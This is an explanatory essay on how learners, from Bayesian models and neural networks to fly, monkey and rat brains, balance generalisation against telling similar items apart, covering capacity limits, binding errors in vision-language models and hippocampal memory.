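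One of Smith and colleagues' results does not fit the model. Some children had the same training, but the experimenter said "here is one, here is another" instead of naming the objects. These children chose by shape within the familiar categories but not in new ones. The model doesn't use names, so it predicts that they should also have learned the shape bias, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have. Alternatively, the bias may be specific to naming, which a model of marbles in bags would leave out.

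The right feature to generalise by depends on the kind of thing being named. Before the age of three, children extend names for solid objects by shape and names for substances by material. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort categories into kinds and learn a separate overhypothesis for each kind. The extended model learned the distinction between objects and substances from two categories of each. Teaching this distinction to children may be harder. When Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of children a shape bias and another a material bias, only the group taught the shape bias learned it.

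Learning the prior partly answers the complaint that Bayesian modellers choose priors to suit their results. But the model starts with colour, shape and texture as separate features, and "every bag is uniform" would mean something else if colour were replaced by a "grue" version. The model also needs a fixed prior at the top level. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and hope the top-level ones can be simple and general.

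### The Bayesian Occam's razor

A learner that can consider only a short list of concepts will never learn one that isn't on the list. Sanjana and Tenenbaum avoided this by letting their model combine clusters from its tree of animals. If the model could use only single clusters, it would draw the same conclusions from a disease found in cows and squirrels as from one found in chimps and squirrels, although horses seem much more likely to catch the first disease.

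A learner that can combine clusters freely can build any set of species, including Watanabe's odd ones, so it risks generalising too much or too little. If it considered only simplicity, it would over-generalise, because a single large cluster can always cover the examples. It would under-generalise if it considered only closeness of fit, because it could cover the examples with a separate cluster for each species seen. The Bayesian Occam's razor balances these risks with a prior that penalises each extra cluster and a likelihood that penalises each extra species in the set.

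Suppose the tree for the three birds has a cluster for each species, another for the two swans and another for all three birds. Suppose also that each extra cluster makes a hypothesis 20 times less probable before the learner sees any cases. "Mute swans and mallards" needs two clusters, while "swans" and "all three" need only one each. The table gives the probability that a disease also affects each species, assuming the known cases are a random sample.

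| Known cases | Whooper swans | Mallards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mute swan | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| One mute swan, one mallard | 0.90 | 1 |
| Five mute swans, five mallards | 0.26 | 1 |

After one sick mute swan, the learner expects the disease in whooper swans more than in mallards. Without the penalty for extra clusters, both probabilities would be 0.36, consistent with the ugly duckling theorem. If a mallard then falls sick, the best explanation is that the disease affects all three species. But if none of the next eight cases is a whooper swan, their absence is too unlikely to put down to chance, and the learner accepts that the disease affects only mute swans and mallards, a combination it had considered improbable.

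What counts as simple depends on the tree. If the tree grouped mute swans with mallards, the learner would find "swans" contrived, just as a speaker of Goodman's alternative language would find "green" contrived. The razor limits complexity to what the evidence can justify, but the basic vocabulary has to come from somewhere else.

### Clues that work in more than one place

A learner can get further evidence about which features matter by checking whether they still predict the outcome when circumstances change. Suppose spotted berries are good 90 per cent of the time in one valley and 30 per cent in another, while soft berries are good 80 per cent of the time in both. If a bird finds nine tenths of its spotted berries in the first valley, 84 per cent of the spotted berries it eats are good. Spots therefore look like the better clue in the pooled data, but softness is a safer guide in a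 third valley.

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed this idea into a statistical method called invariant prediction. It relies on the fact that the relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when other things change, as long as nothing alters how those causes produce it. Spots might come from an insect that visits good berries in one valley and bad ones in the other, in which case their link with quality would depend on the local insects.

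The method tests every combination of features and rejects any whose relation to the outcome varies between settings. It then keeps only the features that appear in all the remaining combinations. If the method's assumptions hold, these features are all causes with a probability the researcher sets in advance, such as 95 per cent.

This caution can leave the method selecting nothing. If the settings are too alike, many combinations survive, and they may have no feature in common. Hidden common causes can also mislead the method. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the principle to neural networks in 2019, partly to stop them relying on misleading cues. Their training method looks for a representation from which the same final rule predicts best in every setting. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that this training method can fail even in simple linear cases unless there are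 more training settings than misleading features. They also showed that in more complicated cases it can fail badly in settings unlike those used for training.

Invariance also can't rule out "grue", because all the settings in which people have examined emeralds come before 2050. A learner still has to assume that the links it has found stable will stay stable.

### Giving a neural network a prior

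An ordinary neural network starts training with random weights and has no explicit prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give such a network the preferences of a Bayesian model. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The rule "one or more copies of AB" produces AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their Bayesian prior generated rules at random and made simple ones more probable.

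Training consisted of 25,000 episodes. In each one, a temporary copy of the network learned a new language from a set of strings and then tried to predict other strings from the same language. The researchers used its errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn its language better. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it produces a network that can learn a lot from a little ordinary training.

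McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that earlier researchers had used to test a Bayesian learner. The meta-trained network needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian learner to reach a given score, whereas a network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes to learn a language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner. When McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the prior, the network did worse on languages that needed repetition, which suggests that the content of the prior mattered and not just the extra training.

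The benefit for English was much smaller. The researchers trained networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the standard one 19.75. The gap could be larger when data were scarce. In McCoy and Griffiths's 2023 preprint, small networks trained on 1/32 of the text scored 51.2 with meta-training and 57.4 without it.

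Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) dispute whether the network acquired a prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, they found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. They concluded that the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple rules.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that meta-learning sets only the starting weights. A prior would keep influencing the learner throughout training, but nothing in the network's later training penalises complicated rules. When they trained one of the published networks for longer on each language, its predictions of new strings got worse, most clearly for languages with many possible strings.

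They also tested it on strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could not end a string correctly beyond 38 of each letter, and 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The network did generalise from 16 to 38, but the Bayesian learner had learned the rule itself, which works at any length. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that only the starting weights distinguish a meta-trained network from an ordinary one, so they must encode some inductive bias. Well and colleagues' results suggest that this bias differs from the intended prior and that further training can weaken it.

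Another approach, called in-context learning, lets a trained network adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) applied it to Tenenbaum's number game in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 100,000 rounds generated by Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. The network then received example numbers as input and judged a new number. On sets of examples it had not seen before, its answers had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's, so the prior transferred almost perfectly, at least for this small task.

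The researchers then fine-tuned the network on people's yes-or-no answers for 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Network trained only to imitate it | 0.65 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 |

The Bayesian model's correlation of 0.66 means it accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation here, compared with 91 per cent of the variation in average ratings in Tenenbaum's test with eight people. One reason is that its prior gives some rules too much weight. Given the examples 66 and 78, it assigned "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53, but most people did not notice that rule or did not find it convincing. Fine-tuning gave more weight to even and odd numbers and to numbers with the same last digit. Adjusting only the Bayesian model's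 prior raised the correlation to just 0.67, while adjusting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. People therefore seem to differ from the model in how they relate examples to rules as well as in which rules they prefer.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, used a much broader prior. They trained a transformer on 150 billion symbols from randomly generated systems, each a small network of interacting variables with its own rules, and never trained it on real text. They then gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its weights. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte of text, which is no better than guessing. After a million bytes it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It still predicted text less well than ordinary language models, and it never improved on chance for the binary digits of π, which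 follow a rule that its prior did not help it find. Real text also partly shaped the prior, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random systems by how well the trained model predicted natural language.

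## Can one representation both generalise and tell items apart?

Even a learner with a suitable prior can struggle to keep several similar things in mind at once, because the overlap between representations that helps it generalise also causes interference. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that this trade-off explains why people can hold so little in mind, an old puzzle in psychology.

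### Seven digits and six tones

The puzzle comes from a 1956 article by George Miller. People can repeat back about seven random digits. They can reliably name tones by pitch from a set of up to about six (2.5 bits of information). They can tell at a glance how many dots are in a display, up to about six, although later experiments put this limit at three or four. Miller could not find a common cause, because the limits no longer matched when he measured them all in bits. Seven digits carry about 23 bits and seven English words about 70. He suspected that the similar numbers were a coincidence, and Frankland and colleagues titled their paper as a reply to him.

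Their explanation starts with two ways a representation can help with new cases. A learner can give similar things similar codes, so that what it learns about red berries carries over to orange ones. It can also build codes from reusable parts, which makes them compositional. With separate codes for 16 colours and 16 positions, a learner needs only 32 codes to represent all 256 combinations, including any it has never seen. A conjunctive code instead gives every combination its own unrelated pattern.

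Both methods make codes overlap. By Frankland and colleagues' formula, if 256 colours are evenly spaced along a line and each has a 1,000-digit binary code, the codes of neighbouring colours differ in only about 4 digits. Random codes would differ in about 500. Overlap does little harm when only one item is present, but when there are several, the learner can easily confuse them. Laboratory tests of memory are especially demanding because they use new combinations of features, which require reusable codes, but count only exact answers as correct.

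Frankland and colleagues first simulated this with items that had two features, each with 256 possible values. Similarity between values fell exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. When neighbouring values had almost nothing in common, the simulated learner could identify an item among 256 perfectly, which takes 8 bits. As they made similarity fall more slowly with distance to help the learner generalise, identification dropped to at most about 3 bits, however many items there were.

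They then built a neural network to perform Miller's tasks. It represented each colour, position, tone or number as a pattern of activity, with similar patterns for similar values. To remember a display of coloured squares, it strengthened the connections between the units for each square's colour and those for its position. When given a position, it settled into a pattern from which the researchers read off a colour. The network was nearly perfect with up to three or four squares and much worse with more, as people were in the same experiment. It could identify about 2.5 bits' worth of tones, and was nearly perfect at judging numbers up to three.

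Spacing tones further apart makes any two of them easier to distinguish, but hardly increases how many tones people can identify. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call this puzzling in *A tradeoff between generalization and perceptual capacity in recurrent neural networks*. Frankland and colleagues' network also reproduced this result. Wider spacing changed its patterns of activity only slightly, so it gave little benefit.

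These matches are impressive for a single design, but networks of this type can store only a limited number of patterns even when the patterns are unrelated. Some of the limit may therefore come from the network's size rather than from similarity. The simpler simulation is better evidence for the argument, because its limit appeared only when the researchers introduced similarity. The limits also range from three to seven, so they vary more than the phrase "magical number seven" suggests.

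People can get around the limit in two ways. One is to learn, with practice, a conjunctive code for a familiar combination, such as storing four digits as one well-known date. People who recode digits this way have remembered strings of 100 digits. The other is to attend to items one at a time, which avoids confusion but takes longer.

### A theorem about two tasks

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, including Frankland and Webb, formulated the argument mathematically in *Bound by Semanticity* (2026). They compare two tasks, which can be illustrated with colours chosen at random from a circle of hues. In the similarity task, the learner sees two colours and then a third, called the probe, and has to say which of the first two is closer to it. This measures generalisation, because the probe is new. In the identification task, the probe is one of the two colours shown again, and the learner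 has to say which one. In both tasks, the learner picks each colour with a probability proportional to its similarity to the probe.

The theorem assumes finite resolution, meaning that the learner can't measure similarity beyond a certain distance. In the simplest version, two colours have a similarity of 1 if they are within that distance and 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of the space that counts as similar to an item. On the hue circle, b is 0.5 if each hue counts as similar to everything within a quarter-turn on either side.

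The probability of success in the similarity task, p_S, then follows from three cases. With probability (1 − b)², neither colour counts as similar to the probe, so the learner guesses. With probability b², both do, so it guesses again. In all other cases only the closer colour counts as similar, and the learner picks it. This gives

p_S = ½(1 − b)² + ½b² + 2b(1 − b) = ½ + b − b²

In the identification task, the correct colour always counts as similar to the probe, because it is the probe. The learner has to guess only if the other colour counts as similar too, which has probability b. The probability of success is therefore

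p_I = 1 − b/2

With n items, any number k of the others may count as similar, which leaves the learner a 1/(k + 1) chance of picking the right one. Averaging over k gives

p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

| b | Similarity task, two items | Identification, two items | Identification, four items | Identification, eight items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
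| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A learner with b = 0 recognises every colour it has seen but can only guess about new ones. Raising b to 0.5 improves generalisation but worsens identification. The two conflict only below 0.5. Above it, both get worse because the probe too often counts as similar to both colours.

With many items, identification falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this explains the limits on what people and large neural networks can process at once. But this explanation depends on b staying the same however many items there are, which would be a poor policy. By their formula for the similarity task with eight items, a learner with b = 0.5 succeeds 29 per cent of the time. Narrowing b to 0.17 raises this to 57 per cent, and identification from 25 to 57 per cent. Nurisso and colleagues point out that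 a narrow setting does worse with few items. With two, p_S would be 0.64 instead of 0.75. A learner that could adjust b to the number of items would avoid much of the decline.

The score p_S falls further if some parts of the space are more crowded than others, because b then varies from place to place and its variance has to be subtracted. Noise can lower both scores by giving distant items a small similarity instead of none. If that similarity is 0.1, both scores at b = 0.5 fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

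### Tests on neural networks

Nurisso and colleagues began with a small network. It passed 50 inputs, representing points on a circle, through 10 internal units and then replaced any negative output with zero, an operation called a ReLU. Training it only to reproduce its input improved identification but not generalisation. Training it on the similarity task improved both until the network reached the theoretical limit. After that, identification kept improving while generalisation declined, even though the network was being trained to generalise.

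The trained network had a similarity cut-off that nobody had specified, although the ReLU made one likely by setting negative values to zero. Within the cut-off, similarity declined roughly linearly with distance. The simple theorem therefore described the results only qualitatively, and the researchers derived a separate formula for linear decline, which fitted well.

A more realistic test used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and photographs of 200 species of bird. The network had to tell which of two species a bird belonged to, and which of two species was closer to it in evolution. The researchers fine-tuned it to minimise

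(1 − α) × identification loss + α × similarity loss

where a loss is a measure of error and α sets the balance between the two. At intermediate similarity cut-offs, high values of α improved generalisation by up to 25 per cent and typically reduced identification by 10 to 20 per cent. They also helped with species that the network had not met in training.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network usually gets worse at a task that is given less weight in training. Species that look alike may also be distant relatives, so different features can be useful for the two tasks. For a narrow range of cut-offs, moderate values of α improved both scores compared with training on identification alone, so the network trained only on identification was evidently not at a fundamental limit.

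The researchers also tested three small language models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model the birth years of two people and asked which person was born closer to a third year. Accuracy fell as the third year moved away from both birth years, and the models seemed to have a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. This is a good test of finite resolution because the correct answer stays just as clear as the third year moves away. If one person was born in 1550 and the other in 1650, the first is 100 years closer whether the third year is 1500 or 1400.

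But the same models identified people more accurately than the theorem predicted. When the researchers listed up to 100 people born between 800 and 1599 and asked who was born in a given year, all three models did well, and accuracy fell only slowly as the list grew. A resolution of 75 years on either side would make b nearly 0.2 over this range, so the theorem would predict a success rate of about 5 per cent with 100 people. The models could probably find the right person by matching the digits of the year, without using the representation they used to compare dates.

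Evidence from two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, is mixed. The researchers showed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B a red cross and four black shapes, one near each corner of the image, and asked which shape was closest to the cross. Both models were accurate when the cross was near a shape and much less accurate elsewhere. Some of this drop is unrelated to resolution, because a cross near the middle is almost equally far from all four shapes. In a test with 4 to 12 coloured squares, identification got worse as the number of squares increased. The decline was in line with the theorem once the researchers had fitted b to each model. The models' scores for wrong colours also levelled off beyond a certain difference in hue, as finite resolution implies.

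All five models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025. Nurisso and colleagues found finite resolution in these models but not the trade-off itself, which they describe as "still outstanding" for large models.

### How universal is the limit?

Nurisso and colleagues call their curve universal because b alone determines both scores in any uniform space, whether the items are colours, dates or positions. The curve does depend on how similarity declines with distance. With their formula for straight-line decline on a circle, a learner can reach 0.81 on both tasks at once, compared with 0.75 when similarity is all or nothing.

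The conflict can disappear if similarity falls exponentially with distance and the learner can register any value, however small. On a hue circle with a circumference of 1, a decay rate of 10 gives a p_S of 0.79 and a p_I of 0.86, while a rate of 100 gives 0.97 and 0.99. Nurisso and colleagues state that both scores approach 1 as the decay becomes steeper, because only the ratio of the two similarities affects the choice. At a rate of 100, colours at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 from the probe have similarities of about 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The closer colour is still about 22,000 times as similar, so the learner almost always picks it.

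No brain could register such tiny signals against background noise, so finite resolution is a reasonable assumption for animals. It is less obviously reasonable for computers, because a program can store the exponents, −30 and −40, instead of the similarities and compare them easily. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an artificial network has a coarse cut-off.

The trade-off also depends on how the learner chooses. Suppose that similarity declines in a straight line and the learner always picks the more similar item, instead of choosing in proportion to similarity. It never makes an identification error, because nothing is as similar to an item as the item itself. Its p_S rises as b grows, from 0.88 at b = 0.5 to 1 at b = 1, so there is no trade-off. Choosing in proportion to similarity represents noise in the decision. All real systems have some noise, and the severity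 of the conflict between the two tasks depends on how much.

Adding dimensions also helps. Nurisso and colleagues repeated their calculations for items that varied along up to eight dimensions, with similarity declining linearly. The best generalisation score stayed about the same, while identification improved.

The theorem also applies only when the learner uses the same measure of similarity for both tasks. A learner with two representations could identify items using one with b = 0, scoring 1, and generalise using another with b = 0.5, scoring 0.75. *The Price of Meaning* (2026), which proves a related theorem about memory systems that retrieve items by meaning, argues that a second representation doesn't avoid the trade-off, because adding keyword search to such a system reduces interference only by reducing how often the system generalises. That is true if the system can't determine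 which kind of search a question needs. A system that can determine this performs no worse on either task, though it has to maintain both representations.

Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover compositional codes. It treats each item as a single point, with no parts that other items could share. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) makes the same point and offers a separate theorem for dual encoders, which turn an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and compare them. That theorem concerns the conflict between accepting a paraphrase of a caption and rejecting a caption with similar wording but a different meaning. Making the lists longer does not remove this limit.

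### Confusing the features of several objects

Compositional codes can fail to distinguish scenes that contain the same features in different combinations. A picture of a red square and a blue circle, for example, may activate the same codes ("red", "blue", "square" and "circle") as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists call the task of keeping track of which features belong together the binding problem. People judging a crowded display quickly sometimes report a combination that was not there, such as a red square when the display contained a green square and a red circle. They avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time.

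Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found similar errors in the leading models of the time, GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four could detect whether a picture contained a green circle among as many as 50 red ones. They had more trouble finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where no single feature distinguished the target. Accuracy on this task was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

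The models' errors depended on which features the objects shared, as well as on how many objects there were. The models counted well up to about five objects and much worse from six, but they counted better when every object had a different colour and shape than when all the objects were identical. In another test, the models had to describe scenes containing sets of three objects, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Mixing up the features in this set could produce a yellow X that was not in the picture. The models made more errors in scenes with more such sets.

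Showing fewer objects at a time usually helped. When Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v on visual analogies, it correctly listed all the features in 85 per cent of problems when every object was in one image, and in 100 per cent when each pair was in a separate image. Its accuracy on the analogies rose from 91 to 99 per cent.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that the models must use compositional codes, since conjunctive codes would keep each object's features together. They could not check this directly because the companies behind the models did not give access to their internal activity. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues did so in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), using an open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They showed it single letters in different colours and compared its representations of them. If the code is compositional, the representation of a green T should be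 moderately similar to those of a green L and a red T, and less similar to that of a red L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with this pattern and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive code. When the model searched for a letter of a particular colour, it also directed more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

Vision-language models have some means of keeping an object's features together. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that the models use internal position markers that don't depend on what is at each position, and traced binding errors to failures of these markers.

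Campbell and colleagues predicted that if extra training solved the problem, it would do so by replacing compositional codes, and would therefore harm generalisation. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL to count the objects in a scene. One gave its answer immediately, and the other first pointed to each object by writing down its coordinates, shape and colour. Both learned to count up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the accuracy of the copy that answered immediately fell to zero, while the copy that pointed remained accurate. Pointing also helped with photographs of real scenes, though neither copy was very good at counting in those.

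The failure of immediate answering fits the prediction, but Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts based on regularities in the training pictures, which differs from switching to conjunctive codes. The success of pointing is easier to interpret. In Molmo, another open model that had learned to point, attention moved from object to object, and when the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the coordinates in the answer changed accordingly. A model that works like this can keep its compositional codes and still avoid confusing objects, but it needs extra steps for each object.

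Newer models also seem to trade time for accuracy. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* describes a 2026 experiment in which Claude and GPT-5.5 had to count between one and four black Ts among black Ls. Claude was right 96.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3 per cent. Both wrote more intermediate reasoning as the displays got more crowded, and GPT-5.5 sometimes used more than a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) for one picture. The 2024 models could usually count up to four targets too, although their displays had no distractors.

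Much denser scenes still cause errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), GPT-6.1 had to list every shape in each of 50 crowded pictures and state how many there were of each kind. Its list was perfect for 20 pictures, but its counts were wrong for 19 of those. For one picture with 173 shapes, the list was correct but the stated counts added up to 188. The model had evidently represented the shapes well enough to list each one, but did not use the list to work out the totals.

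Other visual tasks remain very hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or finding matching constellations. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Binding errors may contribute to these failures, but counting tangled loops also requires following each line through its crossings, which is difficult even when there are no colours or shapes to mix up.

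## How do brains combine generalisation and discrimination?

Nurisso and colleagues' theorem applies to learners that use a single measure of similarity both to generalise and to identify items. Brains have more options, because they can vary how many neurons respond to an input, change their representations as they learn, and store detailed memories separately from general knowledge.

### How many neurons should respond?

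Suppose a monkey gets a reward after seeing a blue square or a green diamond, but not after a blue diamond or a green square. This is an exclusive-or rule, and neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward. A neuron can't predict it if it only adds up weighted signals from colour neurons and shape neurons and fires when the total passes a threshold. The weights for blue and square would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for green and diamond, so all four would add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for blue and diamond would have to add up to less than the threshold, and so would those for green and square, so the same four weights would also have to add up to less than twice the threshold.

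Neurons that respond to combinations, such as blue with square, solve this problem. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes this mixed selectivity in single neurons of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules.

In another 2013 paper, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi worked out how mixing affects generalisation. Each neuron in their model receives signals from several sources through random weights and fires only if the total passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the code sparser, meaning fewer neurons respond to each input. The table gives an illustrative calculation for a large group of such neurons. Before mixing, the original pattern has a correlation of 0.5 with the pattern for a different stimulus and 0.9 with the pattern for a noisy copy of the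 same stimulus.

| Share of neurons responding | Correlation with a different stimulus after mixing | Correlation with a noisy copy after mixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Mixing pulls apart the representations of different stimuli, which helps the brain discriminate between them. But it also pulls apart noisy copies of the same stimulus, which the brain should treat alike. A sparser code, in which fewer neurons respond, strengthens both effects. Barak and colleagues found that the best share of responding neurons depended on the task, but was close to 10 per cent in all the realistic cases they analysed.

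Fruit flies have a code of roughly this density. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) reviews research on Kenyon cells, the 2,000 or so neurons in which a fly links odours with reward or punishment. In one set of experiments, an odour activated 59 per cent of the neurons that feed into the Kenyon cells, but only 6 per cent of the Kenyon cells themselves. When experimenters removed the inhibition that keeps this share low, flies got worse at learning to discriminate similar odours. But a code with only one cell for each odour would be too sparse, because the fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to fire.

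Flies can also discriminate in one situation and generalise in another after the same training. Experimenters paired odour A, but not a similar odour A′, with artificial punishment. The flies then preferred A′ when choosing between it and A, but avoided A′ when choosing between it and an unrelated odour. Parnas and colleagues suggest that some Kenyon cells respond when an odour begins and others when it ends, which helps flies compare two odours as they move from one to the other.

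How sparse a neural code should be depends on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) studied the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In cats, each of the cerebellum's main output neurons receives signals from about 200,000 granule cells, which get theirs from only about 7,000 input fibres. Theorists have argued since around 1970 that this expansion gives each input a sparse and distinctive code. In simulations where the network had to sort random patterns into two categories, the best share of active granule cells was below 10 per cent, regardless of the number of patterns or the amount of noise. When the network had to learn an output that varied smoothly with the input, a much denser code was best.

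If categories are random, overlap between the codes for different patterns only causes interference. In reaching for a cup, by contrast, a slightly different arm position usually calls for a slightly different movement, so overlap helps the cerebellum to generalise. Xie and colleagues describe this as a difference in inductive bias. They break the function that the network has to learn into waves, some changing gradually with the input and others rapidly. The expected error on new inputs is then

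error = C₁ Σ [ c / (C₂ + λ) ]²

where the sum runs over the waves, c is how much of a wave the function contains, and λ is how strongly the code favours that wave. C₁ and C₂ are the same for every wave. Dense codes have relatively large values of λ for gradual waves, while sparse codes do better with rapid ones.

In models of particular circuits, the best code for predicting the motion of a two-jointed arm was much denser than the best code for representing odours in a fly. This may explain why several recent studies have found dense activity in granule cells, contrary to the older theories. It is still only a prediction that parts of the cerebellum with different jobs adjust their density to suit those jobs.

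### How learning changes the code

Brains can also change what their neurons represent as they learn which differences matter. To study this, neuroscientists treat the firing rates of a group of neurons as coordinates, so that each stimulus corresponds to a point in a space. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which these points spread out. If the monkey's four combinations of colour and shape lie at the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base, a flat surface can separate them by colour, by shape or by reward. If the two rewarded combinations lie at one end of a line and the other two at the opposite end, a flat surface can separate them only by reward.

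*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) associates high-dimensional codes with good discrimination but poor generalisation, and one-dimensional codes with the reverse. Disentangled codes fall between the two, preserving information about several features while still generalising well.

Researchers often measure dimensionality with decoders, which are statistical programs that learn to read a feature from neural activity. They train one decoder for every way of dividing the stimuli into two equal groups and average the decoders' accuracy. To test whether a code is abstract, they use cross-condition decoding. For example, they train a decoder to predict reward using only blue trials, then test it on green ones. A decoder that has only learned to recognise squares will fail, because on green trials the diamond brings the reward. A decoder can pass this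 test only if the neurons represent reward in a similar way for both colours.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) used these methods while two macaques learned this exclusive-or rule. They recorded from 376 prefrontal neurons, starting with the first training session. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady, and they showed what they had learned by looking away more often when no reward was coming.

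Early in training, decoders could identify colour, shape and the rule. By the last of four stages of learning, they had become less accurate for colour and shape but not for the rule. They had also become less accurate for the width of the shapes, which varied but never affected the reward. There are 35 ways to divide the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups, and average decoding accuracy across all 35 fell, so the code had become lower-dimensional.

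Cross-condition decoding of the rule improved, but the decoder might have been detecting that a monkey expected a reward or was preparing to move. A second experiment ruled this out by adding two colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rule as blue and green. The researchers analysed activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. At first, neurons' preferences between the old colours were not reliably related to their preferences between the new ones. By the end, the two were correlated at 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other pair about as well as an ordinary decoder.

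Over the same period, decoders became less accurate at distinguishing the old pair of colours from the new pair. The prefrontal code therefore became more general partly by losing detail, although the monkeys could presumably still see the difference, since other brain areas represent colour. Wójcik and colleagues moved their electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of neurons rather than following individual cells. They also used only one rule, and suggest that an animal that must switch between conflicting tasks might keep a high-dimensional code.

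*Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* reports that two monkeys reused patterns of activity related to decisions when they moved between similar tasks. They did not reuse these patterns when the experimenters reversed the first task, even though the movements were the same.

### Two memory systems

Discarding details is risky because they may matter later. A squirrel, for example, has to remember exactly where it hid its nuts (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021, *How do we generalize?*). But an animal also needs knowledge that leaves out such details to cope with new situations.

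According to the theory of complementary learning systems, discrimination and generalisation depend on different parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual events. Connections elsewhere, especially in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, change slowly and come to reflect what many events have in common. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between learning new things quickly and preserving what the network has already learned.

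The hippocampus has to keep similar events apart and recall them from incomplete reminders. It does the first through pattern separation, which gives similar inputs more distinct representations, and the second through pattern completion, which restores a whole stored representation from part of it. According to *Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function*, separation depends on the dentate gyrus, a region where only 1 to 2 per cent of the main cells are active at a time. The dentate gyrus sends signals to another region, CA3, whose cells also connect to one another. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) explains how these connections could complete a memory.

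Completion needs separation, as a small example shows. Suppose a cell fires whenever two of its strongly connected partners do. If cells 1 to 4 fire together during one event and strengthen their connections, a reminder that activates cells 1 and 2 will also activate cells 3 and 4. But if cells 3 to 6 store a second event, a reminder that activates cells 3 and 4 will activate all six and blend the two memories. Storing the events in separate sets of cells would prevent this.

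Joshua Neunuebel and James Knierim measured pattern separation and pattern completion in rats in 2014. The rats ran around a marked track surrounded by more distant landmarks. The experimenters then rotated the track one way and the landmarks the other, so that familiar cues conflicted. Activity in the dentate gyrus changed drastically, as pattern separation would produce. CA3 responded coherently, and its activity was closer to the original pattern than its input from the dentate gyrus was, which is evidence of pattern completion.

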